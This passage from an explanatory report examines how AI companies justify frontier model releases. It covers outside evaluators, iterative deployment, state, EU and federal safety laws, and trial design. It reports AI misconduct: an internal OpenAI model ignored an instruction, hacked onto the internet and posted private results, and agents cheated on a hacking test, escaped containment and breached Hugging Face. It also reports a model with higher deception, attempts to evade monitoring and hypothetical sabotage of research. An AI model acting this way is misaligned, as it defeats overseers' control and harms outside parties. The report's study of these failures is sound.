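Assessors still have much less access than employees do, as Transluce acknowledges. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who have something awkward to report. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet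 for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noticed that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats such a check as central to an audit. OpenAI's programme is therefore mostly deeper testing and review, though the company also presents it as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

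By December, the pledges had led to agreements and some access, but the main results were still to come. Transluce's six-week period was due to start early that month, and Apollo's four-month period, counted from the announcement, would run until mid-March.

### When a famous name makes weak evidence look strong

Some critics think outside evaluation can make matters worse. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that it moves the burden of proof away from the companies. If evaluators have to demonstrate a danger before anyone objects to a release, a company can benefit because the science is too immature to demonstrate much. The essay favours caution because experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how to make it safe.

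A well-known evaluator's name can also make readers overestimate a test, even when the evaluator has said nothing false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short evaluation would catch a dangerous model 20% of the time and would never fail a safe one. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1/0.8, or 1.25. A reader who assumes that the evaluator would have caught a dangerous model 95% of the time would multiply the odds by 1/0.05, or 20.

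The companies' control over access makes the problem worse. A developer that can choose its evaluators may prefer those who ask for less, and readers will mostly see the results of evaluations that went ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

These are good reasons to distrust a bare statement that outsiders tested a model, but weaker reasons to give up outside tests. Without those tests, only developers would report on their models, and the burden of proof would not return to them just because METR had stopped testing. An evaluator can also limit the false comfort by publishing the conditions it worked under and declining to give a verdict when it has too little evidence, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6.

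## Is it reasonable to release on judgement and fix problems afterwards?

Releasing on judgement and fixing problems afterwards can be reasonable when a fault does little damage and the company can notice and fix it. Many of early chatbots' mistakes were like this. The approach is much harder to justify for the dangers that safety frameworks list, because a single failure could kill many people or be impossible to undo.

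OpenAI calls its version of the practice iterative deployment: releasing a system, observing its faults in use and strengthening safeguards in response. Its defenders accept that the evidence at release is incomplete, but argue that some of the missing evidence can't exist until people use the model.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that theory alone can't predict every problem, so the company has to test its systems in the real world. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations probably won't appear in 100,000 tests, but it will occur about ten times a day in a product with ten million daily conversations. Users also try things that no tester thought of. *Our approach to AI safety* credits real-world use with making OpenAI's policies on misuse more precise.

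Delaying a release also has drawbacks. People go without a useful tool, and schools, employers and governments get less practice with the technology. If a company holds back three models and then releases the fourth, everyone has to adjust to four steps of progress at once.

In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. It now regards each model as one in a series, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, disputed several of the company's assumptions but accepted iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, given proper precautions.

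The best recent evidence for releasing on judgement and fixing problems afterwards comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A small group of staff used a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This shows that use can reveal faults that tests miss, and that it can do so without a public launch.

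Even this trial wasn't fully contained. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI apparently took at least ten weeks to disclose this.

### Early rules may be wrong

Companies can also learn by trying out their safety rules. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that they should adopt rough commitments early and revise them, as they do with products. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk because they study only accidents that damage the reactor core. To put numbers on the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon, a company would need to know which steps a model makes easier, for which attackers, and by how much. There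 are no past cases to study, and good answers may not be available until dangerous systems exist.

Karnofsky thought that mature risk management could take decades, as it had in other industries. He was unconvinced by calls to halt AI development or put off regulation until then. He suggested that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour in early commitments, and more to whether companies resolve open questions and how often they revise the commitments.

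Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned replacing a junior researcher, supports his argument. Its weakness became much clearer once Anthropic had to apply it to Claude Opus 4.6, and the company soon replaced it. A law fixing the original threshold would have made the mistake harder to correct. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same revision, so frequent revision can also weaken a policy.

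The argument justifies imperfect rules better than risky releases, because a company can replace a bad threshold next month but can't undo an attack that its model made possible. If the company's methods are early and weakly justified, as Karnofsky expects, its safety claims should be modest.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central claim that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures are getting larger as systems become more capable.

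In the interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (WBOI, 2026), Robinson said that releasing on judgement and fixing problems afterwards had worked well for chatbots, but that agents, which take actions in the world, need far more redundancy. If a tired aircraft mechanic ticks the wrong box, other checks should stop the mistake from becoming a disaster. He didn't think AI companies had anything comparable.

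He also thought they lacked the people to build it. In passages of the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. That is one person's recollection, but Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". Achiam thought practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

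Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that Robinson is neither a data scientist nor a programmer. His team explained the models to outsiders. He is therefore better placed to describe how OpenAI prepared its safety claims than to judge how likely its models are to escape human control.

His claim about scale depends on whether the damage from each failure grows faster than the company learns to prevent failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of models has half as many serious failures as the last, but each failure does four times as much damage. If the first generation has eight failures that do 8 units of damage in total, the fourth has one failure that does 64. If the damage per failure grew by only 50% each generation, total damage would fall to about 3.4 units. Nobody seems to have measured either rate for AI.

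Averages matter much less if a failure can't be undone. If each release carries a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster across ten releases is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes Robinson as saying that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

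Engineers from aviation could help AI companies add redundancy and plan more carefully, but Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that nobody yet knows how to solve alignment. He therefore wants new science before companies build significantly more capable systems. If that science takes decades, his proposal would require the long wait that Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. According to Mint, OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. These measures are relevant but don't address Robinson's point about missing expertise.

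### Learning about a flaw or just shipping it

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, agreed with Robinson and regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment". He still thought companies should learn from use what they can't learn any other way. But he objected to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up the release without helping the company learn faster.

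Suppose a company's testers have found a prompt that reliably defeats its model's safeguards. Releasing the model to millions of people would teach the company little more about that prompt and would expose many more people to its effects. The company might still be able to defend the release, since most software ships with known bugs and some are harmless. But it would have to argue that the harm is acceptable, because it couldn't claim that it needed the release to learn about the problem.

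An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told Brundage that he shouldn't regret the term "iterative deployment". Roon wrote that the approach had been "a massive success", and that if it has now become too dangerous to take much further, people will have learned that from using it. Brundage answered that people mean very different things by the term, and that he had no regrets if it only meant getting some real-world experience.

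Roon is right that a company can learn to stop from a failure. But the lesson is worth having only if the harm from the failure was tolerable and the company does stop. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that the method works well only for a company that also uses it to learn when to stop.

Brundage had already criticised OpenAI's account of its safety philosophy for subtly favouring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A safety case instead requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough to release. If a company waits for proof of danger and expects that proof to come from use, it will nearly always release the model before it has the proof.

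### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model. The models cheated on the test, escaped from an isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, Transformer reports. Altman called it OpenAI's "most severe" incident to date, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

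The breach shows that a model can harm outsiders without a public release, so a safety decision made just before launch may come too late. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to be part of the experiment, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers.

More testing before release also carries a risk, because each test without guardrails gives the model another chance to escape if the containment is weak.

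The breach is much weaker evidence about the models that customers use, because the ones involved had fewer protections. It also does not show that learning from ordinary chatbot use was a mistake. Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly say that OpenAI learned from the incident, but another company suffered part of the harm.

OpenAI was also slow to realise what had happened, and a company can't correct a failure quickly if it doesn't know the failure is its own. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

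### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* says that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, reportedly attributed the cancellation to poor results on alignment tests and higher levels of deception. OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

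This case supports OpenAI's reply to Robinson. The company found a problem through its own tests before customers did, and gave up a planned flagship release. That is evidence against the view that safety tests never affect a launch.

But the tests stopped a model that failed them, and a model that passes when it shouldn't is a harder problem. Outsiders also don't know what result OpenAI would have accepted, so they can't tell whether it followed a rule or made a judgement. OpenAI made the decision under intense public scrutiny, which makes it weaker evidence of what the company would do with less attention on it.

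OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. A pass on the same tests would be less reassuring if the company had used GPT-6.1's results to train the newer model.

### When the method is sound

Releasing a model on judgement and fixing problems afterwards is reasonable when the harm is small, visible, reversible and traceable to a cause. The harm must be small enough for the first people affected to bear, because they suffer it before the company has learned anything. The company must see the harm, or it will mistake a lack of reports for evidence that the model is safe. It must also be able to reverse the damage and withdraw the model. Finally, it must know the cause, or its fix may leave the fault in place.

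| Risk | Small? | Visible? | Reversible? | Traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and needless refusals | Usually | Usually, because users complain | Usually | Usually |
| Encouraging delusions or self-harm | No, for the person affected | Often not, because the conversation is private | Not always | Often hard, because people have other troubles too |
| Agents exceeding their instructions | If they can reach little | If the company monitors them | Often, with backups | If the records are complete |
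| Help with hacking | Varies widely | Often late | Partly | Hard, because attackers hide |
| Secret sabotage of AI research | Perhaps at first | Hard to see | Only if found early | Hard |
| Help with biological weapons | No | Perhaps only after an attack | No | Doubtful |
| Loss of human control over AI | No | Perhaps too late | Perhaps not | Perhaps too late to matter |

Only the ordinary errors in the first row usually meet all four conditions, though a wrong answer about medicine can be serious. A company can bring agents closer to meeting the conditions by limiting their access, keeping full records and starting with a few users. Conversations about self-harm fail the conditions even though each case involves one person, because a later fix can't help someone who has died. Simulated conversations like Transluce's can find some of these faults without putting anyone at risk.

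Whether a release can be reversed also depends on how the company releases the model. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weights it has published. Mowshowitz therefore thought that a company that keeps control of its model can responsibly release more aggressively. Nobody knew in 2019 that GPT-2 would turn out to be harmless, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to be careful about a step it couldn't undo. Keeping control may not be enough for agents, since Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson also cited a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop one.

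Some people would rely on holding companies liable after harm occurs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and pointed to the civil and criminal liability companies may face for rogue agents. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it requires someone to trace the harm to that company, and no AI company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

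For biological weapons, a good record after release is almost no evidence that a model is safe. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1% with a safe model and 3% with a dangerous one (invented numbers), a year without an attack would multiply the odds that the model is safe by only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. The company has to rely on what it knew before release, because waiting for the record to become informative means waiting for attacks.

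Sabotage of AI research could be just as hard to learn from. A model might alter a few numbers or steer researchers towards a dead end, and they would have no known right answer to check its work against. If the same model helps to build its successor, the damage could carry over to the new model before anyone notices.

The best remaining argument for learning about severe risks from use is that near misses can reveal weaknesses before they cause serious harm. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to get past guardrails and avoid monitoring. If an agent slips past a filter but does no damage, the company can repair the filter. This works only if small failures come before large ones. They probably will with a careless agent, but a model that waits until it is likely to succeed might not fail in small ways first.

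## What evidence does the law require?

Liability applies after harm occurs, so several governments now require developers to document their safety work in advance. The European Union's requirements for the most capable models took effect in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

A law can require a company to disclose its own safety criteria, to follow them, or to have an outsider verify that it did. It can also set the maximum risk a model may pose, or how strong the company's evidence must be. Without such a standard, a regulator has little basis for rejecting a safety claim that is honest but poorly supported. No American state has set one for frontier models.

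### California holds companies to their own rules

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, reduces the risk, uses outside assessors and reviews the results before a release.

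The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information meets the requirement. A company that released a covered model today and published the card weeks later, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would be breaking the law.

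California receives some evidence that the public doesn't. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. But the law doesn't set a probability of such an incident above which a company must hold a model back. A company could set its own limit at one in a thousand or one in ten million, or set no numerical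 limit.

The consequences of weak evidence therefore depend on what is wrong with it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement is lawful, however, if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company also does nothing illegal if it runs a poor test, describes it accurately and follows its framework. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to ask better questions in its staff survey, for example.

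A company can also change the framework it has to follow. If the change is material, it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to find the justification convincing. A developer could, for example, openly drop a promise to pause.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the act as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such standard, and legislators also dropped a provision letting the attorney general write further rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year to the definitions of who and what the law covers, but it doesn't have to address what counts as an adequate test.

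### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model closely. It requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It doesn't require an independent audit, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it doesn't protect whistleblowers. California's law bars companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Such protections matter for evidence because an employee may be the only person who knows that a published summary left out a bad result.

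Illinois requires independent audits, unlike the other two states. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a summary of the act by the technology reseller Carahsoft. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

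*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. That is an improvement, but "as intended" means as the company intended. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements. If a company's framework allowed it to rely on staff opinion, the auditor might have to report that the company complied.

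Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern those who certify or audit AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment could help developers find auditors and help the public report bad ones, but it wouldn't set the level of risk an auditor should accept.

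### Europe asks for a justification

The EU AI Act comes closer to setting a standard. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's cutoff. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them adversarially for failures, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

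The act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other adequate way that it complies with the act.

Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer defines measurable tiers of risk and decides in advance which are acceptable, with a safety margin. It then gives the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such conditions.

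The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Both exceptions could matter, because Anthropic already justifies some releases by comparing the new model with an earlier one, and good evaluators are scarce.

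The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Under the act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

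European regulators therefore have grounds to reject a weak argument. But the company proposes its own level of acceptable risk, and neither the act nor the code gives a number for it. The public gets at most a summary of the reasoning, which is less than the AI Office sees.

### A voluntary accord and a federal bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could be valuable with good access and the freedom to publish its findings. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* groups the accord with the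 administration's other voluntary safeguards and notes that Congress has not enacted any of the proposed mandatory requirements.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge both whether the company's safety measures were good enough and whether the company followed them.

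Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would treat risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This risk standard could be very permissive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, even though few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster from one product. The test also lets benefits to customers offset the risk of death for people who never use the model.

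The definition doesn't specify how strong the proof must be either. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a new under secretary of commerce would have to find them adequate before granting a licence. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Much would therefore depend on rules that nobody has written. The bill gives verifiers a reason to be careful, because they could lose their licence if models they verified turned out not to meet the standard.

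If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development or use. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas in a safety case the developer bears the burden of proof.

The bill has not left committee, and Trahan is rewriting it. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Her revision of 19 November would keep more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass by early January, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats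 will control both chambers.

The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November, would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine it, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that release would generally depend on the developer following the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This process would be closer to US drug approval than anything now in force, although the bill covers only cyberattacks and certain weapons.

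| Regime | Must the company disclose its test? | Must it follow the test? | Does an outsider verify? | Is there a level of risk or proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, publicly | Yes | No; the company describes its use of outsiders | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, publicly | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes, publicly | Yes | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | No |
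| EU AI Act and code | Mainly to the AI Office | Yes, if it signs the code | Usually, with exceptions | The company sets one and must justify it |
| White House accord | Unclear | Voluntary | Voluntary external auditor | Nothing binding |
| FRONTIER Act (bill as introduced) | Yes, publicly | Yes | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |

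### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, although these laws are meant to bring such events to light. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach apparently caused neither. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The agents were in a hacking test, and it is arguable whether the test was designed to do that. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly anyway.

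The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach, since its definition of an incident includes loss of control even without injury. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, might have missed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

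Enforcement has been light so far. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and no penalties seem to have been made public by the start of December 2026. The best-known complaint came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards applied only if a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It is hard to hold a company to its own rules when it can offer a plausible lenient reading of them.

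### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters argue for disclosure because little is known about which rules would work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) applied that idea to SB 53 a year after it passed. They argue that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. Disclosure helps with both problems because companies have most of the expertise, and publishing their evidence gives lawmakers a basis for later rules.

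This argument has considerable merit, as the short life of Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold showed. Required disclosure also has legal force that a voluntary system card lacks, since a company that lies in its disclosure now risks a penalty. Outsiders can use published details to criticize a company's evidence, as METR did with the staff survey, although METR also needed some details that weren't public.

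The "verify" half is weaker in practice. SB 53 gives no agency an express power to test a model or demand the evidence behind a summary, although Singer and colleagues describe the act as empowering government bodies to check companies' claims. The attorney general could seek records in an investigation, and it would help that companies must keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years.

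Outsiders can check even less, because they can read the published frameworks and transparency reports but not the summaries of internal risk or the incident reports that companies send to the state. In 2027, California will start publishing anonymised, combined information about incidents. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, let alone whether they reported all of them.

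Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a beginning. They say California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed a framework must be. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports. Both moved after working on the study, so their new jobs are a weak reason to distrust it.

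Critics can reply that requiring disclosure without setting a standard may entrench weak evidence. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A company that writes "we will not release a model that scores above 50% on this test" can break the law by releasing one that scores 51%, while a pledge to "consider the totality of the evidence" is almost impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues had already found many frameworks vague in 2025, and the law gives companies another reason to keep them vague.

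The same could happen with tests. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If the whole industry relies on saturated benchmarks and staff surveys, these methods may become the accepted way to comply. Auditors in Illinois would then certify that companies had used them properly.

This is still mostly a prediction. Nobody has shown that frameworks have become vaguer because of SB 53, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for weakening its policy. Lawmakers can still set a standard later, and disclosure gives them a record of what went wrong. But they would have to act on it, and companies that had built their compliance around the existing rules would have a reason to resist.

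## What would an accountable evidence standard have to contain?

Under an accountable standard, an outsider could tell when a company's safety claim had failed, and someone would then have to act. American state laws mostly hold companies to rules the companies wrote themselves, even if those rules are vague. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power have dealt with parts of this problem, and much of what they do would carry over to frontier AI.

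### A claim that could be false

Almost no result could refute the claim that a model gives novices no significant help with biological weapons. If biology students succeeded with the model's help, the company could reply that they weren't novices. If people with the model got further than people without it but didn't finish, the company could reply that the help wasn't significant. Drug regulators avoid such arguments by approving a medicine for a stated condition, dose and group of patients, so a trial can show that it doesn't work for that use.

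Most of the terms in the restated claim below come from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026).

| Part of the claim | Restated version |
|---|---|
| Model | The one the company plans to release, without refusals or filters |
| Population | Adults with at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience and four hours of training in using AI |
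| Comparison | Similar adults with the same laboratory, time and internet access, but no AI |
| Endpoint | Completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production within 39 four-hour sessions |
| Pass rule | The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates lies entirely below 2 |

This claim is much narrower than the original. Participants make a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and the laboratory supplies materials that an attacker would have to obtain. A company whose model passed could say that the model doesn't double a novice's chance of completing this work. To make a claim about weapons, the company would also have to assume that a novice who can't do this work can't make a biological weapon some other way.

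The choice of comparison group also matters. If that group could use last year's models, each new model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last. Five releases that each made success 1.3 times as likely would together make it about 3.7 times as likely (1.3⁵), yet each could pass a test with a limit of 2.

### Setting the pass mark before the test

Researchers who run drug trials normally register their main endpoint in advance so that they can't pick whichever measure looks best afterwards. Hong and colleagues did the same. On the registered endpoint, the AI group did no better than the internet group. But among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI completed the cell-culture task, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. Registration matters here because a company could accurately quote the first result and a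 worried critic the second.

A team can still make changes if it can't use them to favour a result. After the sessions ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because of limits in the materials they had provided. They did this before the people analysing the data knew which participants had used AI.

AI companies have rarely set pass marks of this kind. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks in 2025 and found none that set a measurable pass mark, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, for safeguards against misuse.

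The pass mark also has to stop companies from passing on weak evidence. If it required only "no statistically significant difference", a company could pass by recruiting just ten people. Under the rule in the table, the company must instead rule out a doubling. In the published trial, the interval for the main endpoint ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling. The models would therefore not have passed, even though the people who used them did slightly worse than the others.

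This rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which might object that it is being asked to prove a negative. But requiring critics to show a significant increase before anyone acts would favour the company. The published trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably, so a model that caused one would probably have passed under that rule.

When a test result is inconclusive and the harm could be an epidemic, the company should bear the burden, since it can wait or add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart point out that tests can indicate the latest point at which someone must act, so if a rule requires action only after a test reveals danger, that action may come too late.

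### Tests that become targets

Developers can train towards a published pass mark. This is a serious problem for a fixed set of questions, which a model can memorise, but a smaller one for the laboratory trial, where the obvious way to pass is to make the model less useful to novices who want to make viruses.

Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, the US government's testing body, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that companies should verify models consistently against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. A tester can make a benchmark public enough for this purpose by publishing the method, sample questions and the pass mark, while keeping the other questions secret and replacing them regularly.

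That leaves the problem of running secret questions on a secret model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's attempt to solve it by putting both in a sealed computing environment, where cryptography kept each side from seeing the other's input. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and Singapore's AI safety institute used this setup to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts.

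The pilot is promising, but Flash-Lite is a small model, the environment ran on Google's own cloud, and both accounts of the pilot come from participants. A tester who can't see the weights can't look inside the model for signs of deception, so the method is better suited to running question sets than to searching for it.

### How many people the trial needs

If 6.6% of novices succeed without the model, as in the published trial, a doubling would raise the rate to 13.2%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, is

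*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.066 and *p*₂ = 0.132, this gives about 317 people in each group, or 634 in total. The published trial had 153. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a gap that large, but the work turned out to be much harder than they expected.

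Ruling out a doubling takes more people than detecting one. With 317 in each group, a model that gave no help would have about a 64% chance of passing, because an unlucky result could push the top of the interval above 2. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% takes about 460 people in each group. A model that doubled the success rate would pass only about one time in forty.

The 634 people would spend about 99,000 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would total about $2.5 million, before staff, equipment and materials. That is at most 0.5% of one year's revenue for a company above California's $500 million revenue cutoff, but a start-up might not be able to pay it.

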